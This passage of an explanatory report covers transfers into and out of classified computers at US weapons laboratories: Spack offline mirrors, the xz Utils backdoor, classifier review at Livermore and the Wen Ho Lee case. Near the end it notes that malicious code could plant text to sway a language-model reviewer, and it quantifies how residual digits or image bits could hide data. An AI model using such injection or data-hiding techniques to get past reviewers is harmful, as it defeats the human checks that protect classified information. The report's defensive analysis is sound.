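| 09:46 | Unclassified | She copies the archive and the checksum file into her TO directory |
| By 09:51 | Unclassified | The service queues both files |
| 09:56 to 10:01 | Classified | Both files typically arrive in her FROM directory, in either order |
| 10:02 | Classified | She collects them, and the archive's checksum matches |
| 10:05 | Classified | She unpacks the archive and finds only four of the five files on the manifest |
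| 10:10 | Unclassified | She sends a new archive that includes the copper test |
| 10:20 to 10:25 | Classified | The new archive typically arrives |

The checksum matched the first time because the link had delivered exactly what she sent, but she had forgotten to pack the `tests` directory. Fixing this took her about 20 minutes; on an ordinary network it would have taken seconds.

She should build the program on the classified side and run the copper test there before she adds the plutonium constants or runs a weapon deck. If the result differs from the one on the unclassified side, the problem is in the new files, the build or the machine, not the classified data.

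## Importing outside software and checking it for tampering

The team wrote all five files of its strength model and could check every line. It can't do that with most of the software a simulation needs, because other people wrote it. *Early Experiences with Trinity* (Vaughan, Dinge and colleagues, 2016) reports that Sandia's SIERRA codes, which simulate stress, vibration and airflow, commonly used up to 50 third-party libraries. *Managing HPC Software Complexity with Spack* (Scott, 2026), a set of training slides from Livermore, counts 31 packages for MFEM, which solves equations on a mesh, and 71 for LBANN, which trains neural networks.

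Importing a library doesn't move secrets out of a classified computer, but it does put outside code where it can read them. The library runs with the permissions of whoever started the program, so when a cleared designer runs a weapon calculation, even a file-compression library can read the input deck. The one-way link stops the library from sending the deck out. The library could still change the results slightly, and without nuclear tests, the laboratory couldn't check them against an actual explosion.

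### What a check can show

When people say they have "verified" a file, they may mean any of these:

- The file arrived unchanged.
- The file came from the person or project named as its source.
- The file does nothing harmful.

A matching checksum shows only that a file is identical to the one used to calculate the checksum. If an intruder had already tampered with that original, every copy of it will pass. An intruder who replaces a file on a project's website can also replace the checksum posted next to it, but not a checksum that users already have.

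A digital signature shows that someone with a particular private key signed the file. This establishes the source if the recipient has the right public key and nobody has stolen the private one. But the signer may be malicious or may not have read what they signed.

No check proves that software is harmless. Scanners, tests and human reviewers each find some kinds of harm and miss others.

### Mirrors and offline builds

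Livermore and Los Alamos both use Spack, a package manager, which is a program that installs a package together with everything it depends on. Spack normally downloads source code from the internet and compiles it. Spack's *Mirrors (mirrors.yaml)*, a chapter of its manual, explains what to do where there is no internet access:

1. On a connected machine, the user lists the packages. Spack downloads their source archives into a directory, the mirror, and checks them against known checksums.
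2. The user packs the mirror into one archive and copies it to the isolated site.
3. On the isolated machine, the user unpacks the archive and registers the directory as a mirror. Spack then takes source code from there.

The manual also shows how to mirror a complete software environment. In its example, Spack works out the exact versions on a remote machine, and the user copies the list back to the connected one. If the remote machine were classified, copying the list would be an outward transfer and would need a review. Working out the list on an unclassified machine with the same processors and system software is simpler.

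Approval can take much longer than the transfer. Wilke (2019), in *Using Spack on an "air-gapped" system at the labs*, expected approval to take a week or a month for a restricted system's first mirror, but only a few hours for a small update. Each new mirror would need full approval again, so Wilke wanted to send only the differences. One option was a Git bundle, a file that can hold just the changes since the last transfer.

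Another participant in the discussion warned that a few packages download more files while they install. Such an installation fails on an isolated machine. The failure is a nuisance, but it also exposes a download that the mirror's checksums never covered and that a user on a connected machine might never notice.

Spack can also install precompiled packages, which saves time but makes the contents harder to inspect. According to Spack's *Build Caches*, the program signs these packages by default and verifies the signatures when it installs them. Users can turn verification off, and Spack doesn't yet sign the index that lists a cache's contents. In one of the manual's examples, a single command downloads a cache's public keys and trusts them all. If the keys come from the same server as the packages, an intruder who controls the server can replace both. An isolated site should get the public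 key separately.

Los Alamos has a tool called Kessel that prepares software for offline installation. According to LANL's *Spack Deployments*, Kessel fixes the version of Spack, mirrors the source archives and any Git repositories the team names, and adds the files Spack needs to start. It then builds the software for one system. The guide lists "offline or air-gapped builds" among the uses but doesn't mention classified machines. Its sample configuration leaves CMake, Ninja and Python out of the source mirror, so a site that copied the sample might have to get these tools some other way.

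### Who looks for malicious code

At Livermore, the person who sends a file must make sure it is safe. Livermore Computing's transfer manual describes no malware scan, and the computer coordinator who signs the application approves the account, not each file. Livermore may still scan files elsewhere, for example on the classified machines.

This rule is reasonable for five files that the sender wrote, but for a mirror of 71 packages it gives one person more checking than anyone could do alone. The sender has probably read almost none of the code. Two teams that need the same library may also send different versions, which doubles the checking.

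A laboratory could instead make a small group responsible for one shared mirror. The group would check each version once, and every team would use the same copy. Teams would have to wait for the group to add new packages, but the group would have time to check them.

### Gateways that scan or rebuild files

A managed gateway applies the same checks to every file that passes through it. It may scan files for patterns found in known malware, but this works badly against new malware. It may also rebuild files. For example, it can copy only the pixels of a picture into a new file, which leaves behind anything hidden elsewhere in the original.

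Rebuilding files works much better for pictures and simple documents than for software. A program's content is its instructions, so a gateway that copies them will copy any malicious ones too. Programmers also deliberately include damaged files in their test data to check how their program handles them. A gateway that repaired or rejected those files would break the tests, so somebody would have to make an exception for them, which an attacker could also use.

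In June 2025, DISA announced a managed gateway that uses an Amazon Web Services product to connect an unclassified and a classified "software factory" (a shared set of tools for developing programs). DISA needed official authorisation for the gateway, so somebody presumably assessed its security. But the announcement is mostly about speed and doesn't mention scanning or rebuilding. The announcement is little evidence that the gateway would stop a malicious library, though it is good evidence that the US military can replace hand-carried CDs.

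### The xz Utils backdoor

In 2024, an attacker added a backdoor (a hidden way in) to XZ Utils, a free set of compression tools. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used XZ Utils.

*On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) traces the attack to 2021, when someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful improvements. The project's maintainer was an unpaid volunteer under pressure to release faster, and Tan had apparently become a co-maintainer by the end of 2022. In February 2024, Tan added two compressed test files that contained the backdoor, and released version 5.6.0 the next day.

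The release archive included a build script with malicious changes that were not in the public repository. When a Linux distribution built the package, the script extracted the backdoor from the test files and linked it into the compression library, liblzma. On some distributions the login server, sshd, loads this library indirectly. Anyone with the right private key could then have sent sshd a command in a login attempt, and the backdoor would have run it.

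Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported the attack on 29 March after noticing that logins used too much processor time. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. The usual checks would mostly have missed it:

| Check | Would it have caught the backdoor? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Checksum | No | The malicious archive was the official one |
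| Signature | No | The attacker could sign releases |
| Malware scan | Probably not | The backdoor was new, and the build assembled it from disguised test files |
| Building the archive twice and comparing | No | Both builds would contain the backdoor |
| Reading the changes in the repository | Probably not | The test files were binary data, and the malicious script wasn't there |
| Fuzzing (automatic tests with huge numbers of unusual inputs) | Probably not | Tan had got the public fuzzing service to leave out a feature that the backdoor relied on |
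| Comparing the archive with the repository | Yes, if somebody investigated the difference | The malicious script was only in the archive |
| Measuring speed | Yes | It slowed logins |

Requiring a signature would have made things worse. The signed archives that Tan uploaded by hand contained the malicious script, while the unsigned archive that GitHub generates automatically from the repository did not. In the discussion after Freund's report, Liguori (2024) advised against trusting even the project's older archives, because the attacker clearly had the signing key.

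Comparing the archive with the repository is probably the most useful of these checks, but it finds many harmless differences. Projects written in C often add generated build files to their release archives. Lins and colleagues looked at roughly 61 Debian packages and found only 10 that relied directly on the archive generated from the repository. They suggest that distributions build from the repository, which would have left the backdoor inactive in xz's test files.

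Another defence is to restrict what a build can do. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) describes a sandbox that separates the phases of a build, and finds that it would have kept the backdoor out of liblzma. This is attractive for a laboratory because nobody has to recognise the malicious code first.

Language models might also help with review. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) had two models summarise the differences between the compiled library in version 5.6.0 and an earlier one, then judge whether the changes were malicious. GPT5 correctly said they were, but the smaller GPT5 mini called them benign when it worked from its own summaries. This was a single, already famous attack, so the result doesn't show how often such a reviewer would raise false alarms or miss a new attack.

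The backdoor would probably have done little on a classified network. According to Freund, the script activated it only in builds of Debian or RPM packages, the two common formats for Linux software. Compiling the archive with Spack should therefore have left it inactive, although a ready-made Linux package could have brought it in. Even then, only someone already on the network with the right key could have used it, because the attacker could not have reached sshd from outside. A backdoor that altered results, however, would not need anyone to log in.

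### Late patches and other costs

Some users escaped the xz backdoor because their software was old. conda-forge's *About the xz backdoor* (2024) explains that the newest xz package in this software collection dated from December 2022. Red Hat's *CVE-2024-3094* lists Fedora 41 and Fedora's development version as affected, but no version of Red Hat Enterprise Linux, the company's main product.

A laboratory can get the same protection by pinning versions, which means keeping a chosen version until somebody decides to change it. It can also wait a fixed time before importing a new release, though choosing the delay is partly guesswork. Version 5.6.0 of xz was out for 34 days before the public warning, so a 30-day rule would have let it in four days before that warning.

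Pinning also keeps old flaws in place. In April 2025, the Linux company SUSE (2025) issued a security update rated "important" for its ready-made Spack container. An offline copy from March would have kept the flaw until somebody transferred in an updated copy. Isolation makes some delay tolerable because outsiders can't attack the flaw over the network, but it gives less protection when the flaw is in code that reads files, since a malicious file can arrive by inward transfer.

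A faster route for security fixes makes sense, but somebody still has to review them. Version 5.6.1 of xz, for example, tried to work around errors users had seen in 5.6.0, and it contained an adjusted backdoor. A laboratory also has to know which fixes it needs. Since June 2026, Spack has supported a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a piece of software. If the team makes this list before the inward transfer and keeps a copy on the unclassified side, it can check new warnings against the list without moving anything back out.

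Reproducible builds help detect a different problem, tampering on the machine that compiles the code. If two people separately compile the same source and get identical files, it is unlikely that an intruder tampered with only one of their machines. For common software, users can compare their own build with a public one. Laboratories often can't, because they tune code to their processors, which Scott says can change its speed by a factor of 10 to 100. They would have to do both builds themselves. This is probably worth the computer time for compilers and other tools that affect everything else, but comparing builds won't reveal malicious source code.

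Human review takes the most time. Suppose a code uses 71 packages, each with four releases a year, and a reviewer needs four hours for each release. That makes 284 reviews and 1,136 hours, or more than half of one person's working year. If the three laboratories shared the work, each would do about 95 reviews. Lins and colleagues point to Cargo Vet, a tool that checks a program's dependencies against a list of reviews by people its developers trust.

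Automatic checks can help reviewers decide where to look. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) presents Lily, a tool that runs a new version of a program on automatically generated inputs for ten minutes (fuzzing). Lily records the program's system calls, which are requests to the operating system, for example to open a file. It raises an alarm if an input causes a combination of calls that is unusual for the new version and doesn't occur when the old version gets the same input. It then shows the reviewer the responsible lines. For one real backdoor, in the file server vsFTPd, it narrowed 1,407 changed lines down to seven.

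Lily detected planted backdoors in 83% of its runs on new releases and raised false alarms in 4.3% of its runs on harmless releases. At that false-alarm rate, updating all 71 packages would cause about three false alarms, which is manageable. The missed backdoors are more worrying, and fuzzing reached only about a third of the changed code on average. The 13 test programs did not include xz.

Kokkonis and colleagues argue that any meaningful backdoor must make system calls, because a program can't affect anything outside itself without them. This is true of a backdoor that lets an attacker in, but a weapons laboratory also has to worry about sabotage. A library that returned slightly wrong answers to a simulation would need no unusual system calls, so Lily would have nothing to detect. The team's best chance of noticing the errors is to rerun its test problems with known answers on both the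 unclassified and classified computers after every library update, although a library that gave wrong answers only in weapon calculations would still pass.

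## Reviewing results before they leave

Suppose the copper test gives the same answer on both sides. The programmer adds the plutonium constants, a designer runs a weapon deck, and the run stops early. The people who maintain the unclassified base could probably find the fault if they knew what happened. The programmer has three outputs that might help them: an error message, a table of residuals (numbers that show how closely the code satisfied its equations at each step) and an image of the density inside the simulated object. All three came from a classified input deck, so none can leave until a derivative classifier decides it is unclassified.

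### One file through Livermore's procedure

Most users at Livermore can't send anything out. They have a TO directory on the classified server, but the service doesn't transfer files they put there. To get permission, a user must tell Livermore Computing what kinds of files they want to move and get approval from their division leader or department head. The application form also assigns the user to a pool of derivative classifiers for one year, unless it gives another end date.

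If the programmer has this permission, her error message goes through the steps that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory sets out in its guide for reviewers:

1. She copies `error.txt` into her TO directory on the classified tape server.
2. She contacts a classifier from her pool and usually discusses the contents with them.
3. The classifier logs in to a program called ADCTOOL, finds the file in the queue and moves it to a review area that she can't reach.
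4. The classifier sends a copy to another classified machine and reads it there in a text editor. The original stays in the review area.
5. A second classifier reads the file too, either from a copy or on the first classifier's screen.
6. If both consider it unclassified, the first classifier enters `pass` and states the file type, and ADCTOOL puts the file with others waiting for a tape. Otherwise the classifier enters `fail`, which deletes the file and overwrites the space it occupied.
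7. ADCTOOL adds the result to a README file in her directory.
8. Staff carry the approved file to the unclassified side on tape, and she collects it there.

Livermore Computing tells users to allow 1 to 2 hours for the transfer after the classifier submits the file. That doesn't include the time spent finding two classifiers and waiting for them to read it.

According to the form, a file that passes still needs a separate review under another Department of Energy order before its author can distribute it outside the laboratory.

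### What the rules prevent

The review area stops a user from changing a file after the classifier has read it. Otherwise the programmer could submit a harmless table, wait for approval, and replace it with a different file of the same name before the tape was ready. She could also replace it by accident, for example if she had a script that updated the table every hour.

A small gap remains because the classifiers read a copy, not the original that leaves. If malicious software on the reading machine altered the copy, the classifiers could approve an original they had never seen. They could compare checksums calculated separately on the two machines, but Livermore's guide doesn't mention this.

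Livermore refuses outgoing binary files because a person can't read them directly. A spreadsheet or a saved simulation state needs another program to display it, and that program may leave part of the file out. The rule also excludes TAR archives, which are the best way to send a set of files in, so if the programmer wants to send 20 text files out, she has to submit them separately.

A text file can still be unreadable, because software can write any binary file as a long string of ordinary letters and digits. A classifier should therefore also refuse text that makes no sense.

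Each user has a pool of classifiers, all of whom must understand the work of every user assigned to the pool well enough to review it. Only these classifiers may review the user's files, so if they reject one, the user can't take it to a classifier in another department who knows less about the subject. The user can still choose among the classifiers in the pool, who all have equal authority, and might pick the most lenient. If a classifier falls ill during a review, another in the pool can take over.

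Expiry dates limit how long people keep their access after changing jobs. Without them, a classifier who moved from weapons physics to building management might keep the power to approve weapons files for years because nobody remembered to remove it. Once the date passes, ADCTOOL no longer gives that person access to the pool's files.

Overwriting matters because ordinary deletion usually removes only a file's entry in the disk's index. The data remain until the computer writes something else in the same place. The server sends files to the unclassified side, so a file that a classifier has rejected shouldn't remain on it. The programmer keeps her work because she submitted only a copy.

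### Two classifiers

The second review, a safeguard introduced after the Los Alamos case, can catch honest mistakes and makes it harder for one classifier to release a secret deliberately, though it probably works better against mistakes. None of the ADCTOOL commands in Livermore's guide records a second classifier's approval, so compliance apparently depends on the first classifier. The guide's short instructions require a second review of every file, but a longer and perhaps older passage says departments may add one.

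Two classifiers also catch fewer mistakes than one might expect. Suppose each misses 5% of 1,000 classified files. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss the same file only 2.5 times on average. But if half of the first classifier's 50 misses involve something neither could recognise, such as a connection with a file they have never seen, the second would miss all 25 of those and about one of the others, so about 26 files would get out.

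It would help if the second classifier read the file alone before hearing the first one's opinion. Reading it together on one screen is quicker, but the second classifier is then likely to look where the first one points. It would be better still for the two to check for different things. Livermore's computing centre does this with its own system data. A classifier who administers the system reviews the data first, then a classifier for the transfer service does a routine second review.

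### The order behind the review

The Department of Energy's *Identifying Classified Information* (2014), Order 475.2B, requires a derivative classifier to review new documents that may contain classified information. Sinkula's definition of a document includes computer output, tapes and what appears on a screen.

Order 475.2B is still in force. In August 2026, the Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026) replaced eight older security orders, including the one on information security, and left more of the detail to each site's security plan. But it kept Order 475.2B as the source of the rules on classification.

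The order requires only one reviewer for a new document, so Livermore's second reviewer exceeds the requirement. Los Alamos accepts one classifier's review for a web page on its internal unclassified network, according to Sinkula, though its Classification Office reviews most material intended for the public.

The order does require two reviewers when someone declassifies a document or prepares a version with the classified parts removed. The second must be a derivative declassifier, which is a separate appointment. The programmer therefore has a practical reason to write a short, harmless error message at the start. If she waits until a classifier has marked the long version as classified, removing the sensitive parts would probably count as preparing a redacted version, which needs two reviewers.

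Classifiers can't pass their authority to a colleague, and anyone standing in for them doesn't acquire it. They must retrain every two years. If they miss the training, the department suspends their authority, and if they still haven't completed it 90 days later, the department ends their appointment. The department doesn't punish classifiers for a wrong decision that was within their authority and based on a reasonable reading of the guidance.

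The order makes an exception for printed output. If someone has verified that a program's output is consistent, the laboratory's Classification Officer can decide once that everything it prints is unclassified. A new decision is needed only when someone adds or changes a field. A program that printed only a routine's name, a line number and one of 20 standard error codes might qualify. The exception wouldn't apply to the same output sent through Livermore's electronic service, where a classifier reviews every file.

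Congress later added a requirement for a different group of documents, those of the Department of Energy that contain national security information. Since December 2025, the U.S. Code's *Review of certain documents before declassification and release* (2025) has required the Secretary of Energy to have these documents checked for Restricted Data before they are released or declassified.

### Trusted download at defence contractors

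Companies that do classified work for the US military have the same problem. The Defense Security Service (DSS), which used to oversee their computers, called its solution a trusted download. DSS's *Trusted Download*, which implements rules from 2006, explains that most contractors' classified systems can't distinguish classified from unclassified information by its content. Everything on such a system therefore counts as classified until somebody has reviewed it.

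The reviewer is a "knowledgeable user", someone who uses the system, knows the relevant classification guides well and has been trained in the risks of file transfers. The only method DSS described as safe was to print the file, have this person read the printout, and scan the paper into an unclassified computer. The scan can't carry over anything that the printer didn't print. But a table of results arrives as an image, so someone has to retype it or check the output of text-recognition software.

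DSS allowed electronic transfers in five formats: plain text, web pages, and JPEG, BMP and GIF images. Its instructions show how much an ordinary office file can hide. In a PowerPoint presentation, reviewers had to separate every group of objects and move each object to see whether anything lay behind it. In a Word document, they had to look for hidden text, comments, tracked changes and deleted passages kept by the "Fast Save" feature. A GIF image could contain several frames, and one common viewer showed only some of them.

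Some data can leave without being part of any file. A disk stores files in fixed-size blocks. With 4,096-byte blocks, a 5,000-byte file takes up two blocks and leaves 3,192 bytes unused. Some old operating systems, including Windows 95, filled this slack space with whatever was in the computer's memory, which could be classified. DSS required special copying procedures for those systems. It also required new disks or tapes for every transfer, since a used one might still hold old files.

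FTP sends only the contents of a file, so leftover data on a Livermore user's own disk wouldn't reach the tape server. That data would be a greater risk if someone copied the whole disk.

In some ways the contractor rules were looser than Livermore's. One person could approve a transfer, images could go by the ordinary route, and the government customer could accept in writing the risk of using another format or procedure. Contractors couldn't transfer executable programs under the Windows procedure, but they could transfer reviewed source code and recompile it on the other side. The Unix procedure was stricter about data that nobody could interpret, which the reviewer had to assume was classified.

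The procedure is now called assured file transfer. A DSS manual (2018) has an appendix on it. DSS's successor, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), published the *Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency Assessment and Authorization Process Manual* (2020) and the *Data Transfer Agent Authorization Form* (2020). The form replaces the knowledgeable user with a named data transfer agent but lists the same five formats. Anything copied from a classified system still counts as classified at the system's highest level unless the agent follows the procedure. The rules now rest on a federal regulation, 32 CFR Part 117, according to DCSA's *NISP Authorization Office (NAO)*. The agency's cybersecurity office for contractors publishes the detailed guidance, according to DCSA's *NISP Cybersecurity Office (NCSO)*.

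### What a person can judge

Sinkula describes classifiers at Los Alamos as almost always senior, full-time staff with expertise in a relevant field of science or engineering. Her handbook tells them to ask how people use the information, what a reader could infer from it, and what it would reveal when combined with other unclassified information.

These questions work well for a report or an email, but a table of numbers is harder to review. A classifier can check the headings, the units and whether the values look plausible. They can't tell from the numbers alone whether they are genuine results of the calculation.

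Suppose the table of residuals has 10,000 rows and gives each residual to 16 significant digits. The first three digits show how well the calculation was going. The other 13 look random even in an unaltered table, so malicious code could replace them with anything. Each decimal digit can carry about 3.3 bits, so 13 digits in each of 10,000 rows could hold 54 kilobytes, more than four times the size of the input deck for the copper test. Rounding to three digits removes this space, as long as the malicious code can't alter the program that does the rounding.

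The volume of output also limits review. At one number a second, a classifier would need nearly three hours to read the 10,000 residuals. Reading one density for each of the 500 million cells in the full-weapon simulation at Los Alamos would take almost 16 years without a break, so classifiers can review only a summary of such a run.

The DSS procedures required reviewers to read electronic files in full, but allowed them to read as little as 20% of a large printout. If a printout contained one classified line and the reviewer chose a fifth of the lines at random, they would miss it 80% of the time. If it contained five scattered classified lines, they would miss all five about a third of the time. Sampling works reasonably well when a whole document is at the wrong classification level, but badly when the secret is a single number.

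The rule on association is also hard to apply to numbers. Suppose one file mentions a hollow copper ball, another gives its outer radius as 50 millimetres, and a third gives its mass as 2 kilograms. Copper has a density of 8.96 grams per cubic centimetre, so the metal fills 223 cubic centimetres. A solid ball of the same radius would fill 524, so the hollow has a radius of about 41.5 millimetres. The wall is therefore about 8.5 millimetres thick, a figure that appears in none of the files. If different classifiers reviewed the three files in different months, none of them would have had a reason to do the calculation.

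The rules on compilation limit what a classifier can do about Restricted Data files that are harmless individually but may together reveal a secret. The classifier can classify the collection only if a classification guide covers the case. Otherwise, the Director of the Office of Classification decides. The classifier can hold the files back in the meantime, but only after noticing the risk.

Department of Energy Order 475.2B requires each laboratory to check a representative sample of its classification decisions for errors every year, including a comparable number of unclassified documents from classified subject areas. The laboratory reports the errors by type to the Director of the Office of Classification. The order contains no error rates and doesn't require anyone to publish them.

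Such checks may miss rare mistakes. A sample of 300 decisions would include at least one wrong decision 95% of the time if 1% of all decisions were wrong, but only 26% of the time if 0.1% were. The sample also covers all kinds of documents, so a low error rate for reports and emails wouldn't necessarily apply to tables of simulation output.

### Help from a language model

A language model could read faster than a classifier, but since classifiers can't pass on their authority, it could at most advise them.

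A model would probably be most useful for comparing a new file with everything the laboratory has already released. No human classifier can remember all of that, and a model might notice that a mass approved in May and a radius approved in January describe the same object. The model would have to run on the classified side, where it could also use the classified guides. An index of everything released might itself be classified as a compilation.

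Advice from a model could also make reviews worse. Classifiers who get used to seeing "no problems found" may read less carefully, so the laboratory should have them record their own opinion of each new file before they see the model's. Malicious code could add text to an output file to influence the model. Models also differ in reliability, as the test on the xz backdoor showed, so a laboratory should measure a particular model's reliability before depending on it, perhaps using old files that classifiers have already judged.

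### Deciding the three outputs

The programmer's error message names the routine that failed and gives a good deal of information about where and when. She goes through it line by line:

| Part of the message | Send it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Yield stress below zero" | Yes | It describes a fault in a published equation |
| Routine name and line number | Yes | Both are in the unclassified base |
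| Path of the input deck | No | It may name the weapon |
| Material | No | It may reveal what a part is made of |
| Position of the cell | No | It is a location inside the weapon |
| Time since the start | No | With a position, it may show how fast something moves |
| Temperature and density | No | They are conditions inside the weapon |

The classifiers should reject the complete message and would probably approve a new one with only the first two items. They still have to consider what a reader could infer. A negative yield stress suggests that the equation was used above the metal's melting point. That probably reveals little without a material, a part or a time. But the link between the routine and weapon work may be sensitive, so the programmer should ask what she can say about where the error occurred before she writes a bug report.

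The classifiers should reject the table of residuals in its current form because it has a column for simulated time. Residuals often jump when a shock wave reaches a boundary between two materials, so the time between two jumps may show how long the shock took to cross a layer. Someone who knew the material could estimate the shock's speed and might then work out the layer's thickness. For example, if a shock travels at 5 kilometres a second and takes 2 microseconds to cross a layer, the layer is 10 millimetres thick.

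A shorter table would be safer and probably just as useful. The programmer could keep only the last 100 steps, number them from 1, remove the times, divide each residual by the first one and round the result to three digits. Those digits could carry at most about 120 bytes of hidden data. Both classifiers could also read a table this short in full, and they could reasonably pass it if its pattern reveals nothing about the design.

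The density image can't go by the ordinary route, because it isn't text. Livermore has a separate process for images and films, but its specially designated classifiers should reject this image too. It shows the object's shape and the position of its parts, which is the information that makes the input deck classified. Blurring the image or removing its scale wouldn't reliably help, because the proportions would remain and another file might supply a single dimension, which would restore the scale.

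Even a harmless image would be difficult to check for hidden data. An image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels with three colour values per pixel has 3 million values. Malicious code could hide 375 kilobytes by changing the last bit of each value, with no visible effect. If the programmer needs a picture to explain the problem, she should make one by running the copper test on the unclassified side.

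## How outward review failed at Los Alamos, and what changed in 1999

At Los Alamos in the early 1990s, a user with a Q clearance could mark his own file unclassified and move it to the unclassified side without a classifier's approval. In 1993 and 1994, Wen Ho Lee did this with nuclear weapon codes, data and input decks. Lee worked on simulation codes in X Division, which designs thermonuclear weapons. The laboratory didn't discover the transfers until 1999.

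### Four partitions and one file store

The indictment in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico describes four colour-coded groups of computers, called partitions, two of which are relevant here. The green, or Open, partition was for unclassified work, and its users needed no clearance. The red, or Secure, partition was for users with a Q clearance, who could do both classified and unclassified work there.

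Until 1995, all the partitions shared one archive, the Common File System. Every file in it had a colour and a classification level. Red files could be stored only in red directories, and nobody could open them from the green partition. Green files could be stored in directories of either colour.

Scientists had a good reason to move files from red to green. The red partition had more computing power, so X Division staff often moved unclassified problems up to it, ran them there and moved the results back down. Reno and Freeh (2000), in *Investigation and Prosecution of Dr. Wen Ho Lee*, a statement to Congress by the attorney general and the director of the FBI, describe how a file went down:

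1. On a red machine, the user saved the file with the option "CL=U", for "classification level equals unclassified".
2. The user moved it to the green partition with a computer called Machine C.
3. The user saved it in a green directory.

The rules made the user responsible for checking that the file contained nothing classified. The software apparently relied on the label the user had typed.

People who worked at Los Alamos disagree about whether its unclassified and classified sides were physically separate before 1995. Daukantas, in *Energy labs tighten up*, quotes a retired staff member, Chris Mechels, who said they were not, and a laboratory spokesman who said the networks had always been separate. Both could be right if the networks had separate cables but shared a file store, because files could still cross through the store. The indictment supports Mechels on the store, which Los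 Alamos split into two systems on separate networks in 1995.

### What Lee moved

The indictment lists 19 TAR archives. Lee packed most of them on the red side and then moved them down, but in some cases he moved the files first and packed them on a green machine. Fifteen archives were Secret Restricted Data and four were Confidential:

| Main contents | Archives | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Source codes and their libraries | 9 | 7 Secret, 2 Confidential |
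| Input decks, weapon shapes and test problems | 5 | 4 Secret, 1 Confidential |
| Tables of material properties | 3 | Secret |
| Codes, decks and data together | 1 | Secret |
| Images from simulations, with unclassified files | 1 | Confidential |

Daté's *FBI uses computer forensics in case against Lee* gives the FBI's total as 806 megabytes. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Report on the Government's Handling of the Investigation and Prosecution* (2001) equates more than 800 megabytes to over 400,000 pages. Reno and Freeh put the downloading at nearly 40 hours over 70 days, an average of about 34 minutes a day.

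Lee then copied the files to nine portable tapes. X Division scientists didn't have their own tape drives at the time, so he used a colleague's computer in another division. That computer couldn't reach the red partition, so he could make the tapes there only because he had already moved the files to green.

Several archives mixed classified and unclassified files. In three of them, most of the files were unclassified (22 of 25, 42 of 55 and 10 of 12). A reviewer who opened two of those 12 files at random would have had a 68% chance of finding nothing classified. Another archive contained 19 smaller archives, which a reviewer would have had to unpack one by one. Livermore's current ban on outgoing archives avoids this problem.

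### Why the rule failed

The file store kept files labelled classified out of the green partition, but the fault was that the person who wanted to move a file also set its label and certified that the label was right.

Self-certification gives no protection against someone who deliberately mislabels a file. It also gives little protection against honest mistakes, because a scientist with a deadline has a reason to decide quickly that a file is harmless, and nobody else checks the file. The system had defaults to prevent accidental transfers, and Reno and Freeh report that Lee spent hours failing to move classified files before he found a way. But these defaults only made the process cumbersome, and none required a second person to be involved.

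The system also logged which user moved each file and what the file contained, and investigators later used this log to reconstruct Lee's steps. According to laboratory officials, few people knew about the tracking, so it can't have deterred many users. Nobody seems to have checked the log for suspicious transfers. The files stayed on the green side for about five years, until Lee deleted them in January and February 1999. Investigators learned of the files only in March, when they found a printed list in his office.

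The Senate Judiciary Committee blames the investigators as well. In 1994 the government learned that Lee had helped Chinese scientists with computer codes, but nobody examined his computer. Lee was under investigation for part of the time he was moving files.

Fred Upton, who chaired an October 1999 hearing on the laboratories' security, said that two of the department's security offices had identified unauthorised transfers as a problem five years earlier (House Commerce Committee, *The State of Security at the Department of Energy's Nuclear Weapon Laboratories*, 2000). According to Upton, the laboratories and the department had replied that computer security wasn't worth the cost and that they would accept the risk. The department was still drafting a policy on such transfers when the hearing took place.

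### The charges and the defence

In December 1999, a grand jury charged Lee with 59 counts of mishandling classified information. Reno and Freeh called his conduct deliberate, pointing out that he had removed classification markings from three documents and had deleted more than 360 files from the green side in early 1999, starting three days after an FBI interview. His colleagues would have testified that he had no work-related reason to assemble the files. Even so, the FBI found no direct evidence that he gave secrets to a foreign government, and prosecutors didn't charge him with espionage.

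Lee's lawyers admitted the transfers but denied criminal intent. According to Daté, his lead lawyer, Mark Holscher, suggested at a hearing that Lee might have wanted to avoid opening and closing a safe every morning and night. Holscher also said the files were behind three passwords. Avoiding the safe explains why someone might keep working files in a convenient place, but it is a less convincing reason for copying whole weapon codes to tape.

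The two sides also disagreed about how sensitive the files were. Stephen Younger, who ran nuclear weapons work at Los Alamos, testified that in the wrong hands they could "change the global strategic balance". Experts for the defence rated them much less sensitive, and the defence argued that the material was already public. Reno and Freeh objected that these experts hadn't reviewed the tapes, but acknowledged that the judge gave weight to the experts' testimony.

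When Lee moved the files, their handling category was "protect as restricted data", or PARD. Los Alamos used it for scientific data that was too voluminous and changed too often for anyone to assess piece by piece. Officials assigned the Secret and Confidential levels only after the laboratory had fired Lee. Staff could leave PARD material on a desk overnight, but they had to keep it on secure premises and off unclassified computers. So the category weakens the claim that everyone at the time treated these files as the laboratory's greatest secrets, but it didn't permit the transfers. Such bulk data was also hard to review in practice, because even a conscientious user would have had no earlier decision about its classification level to rely on.

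Lee pleaded guilty to one count on 13 September 2000. *Transcript of Proceedings* (U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico, 2000) records an agreed sentence of 278 days, which he had already served. The other 58 counts were to be dismissed. In *Factual Basis for Plea of Dr. Wen Ho Lee* (Lee, 2000), he admitted using an unsecure computer to download one of the 19 archives to a tape, and keeping that tape where he knew he wasn't allowed to have it. He also swore that he had never let any unauthorised person have the tapes or files.

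Judge James Parker told Lee that his crime was serious and deserved punishment, but that the punishment had been harsh, according to The New York Times' *Statement of Judge In Los Alamos Case* (2000). Lee had spent nine months in pretrial custody, much of it in solitary confinement. Parker said Lee had been "terribly wronged" by this and that the executive branch had led the court astray.

Some of Lee's supporters believed the government had singled him out because he was born in Taiwan. The Senate Judiciary Committee rejected this, but criticised his treatment in jail and called the investigation inept. It also found Lee had repeatedly lied to investigators and concluded that the whole truth would probably never come out. Seven tapes were missing when the grand jury charged him, and he later revealed he had made copies.

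### The suspension of April 1999

On 2 April 1999, Energy Secretary Bill Richardson suspended all classified computing at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. He lifted the suspension two weeks later. Richardson (1999), in *Statement by Secretary of Energy Bill Richardson*, listed the main changes:

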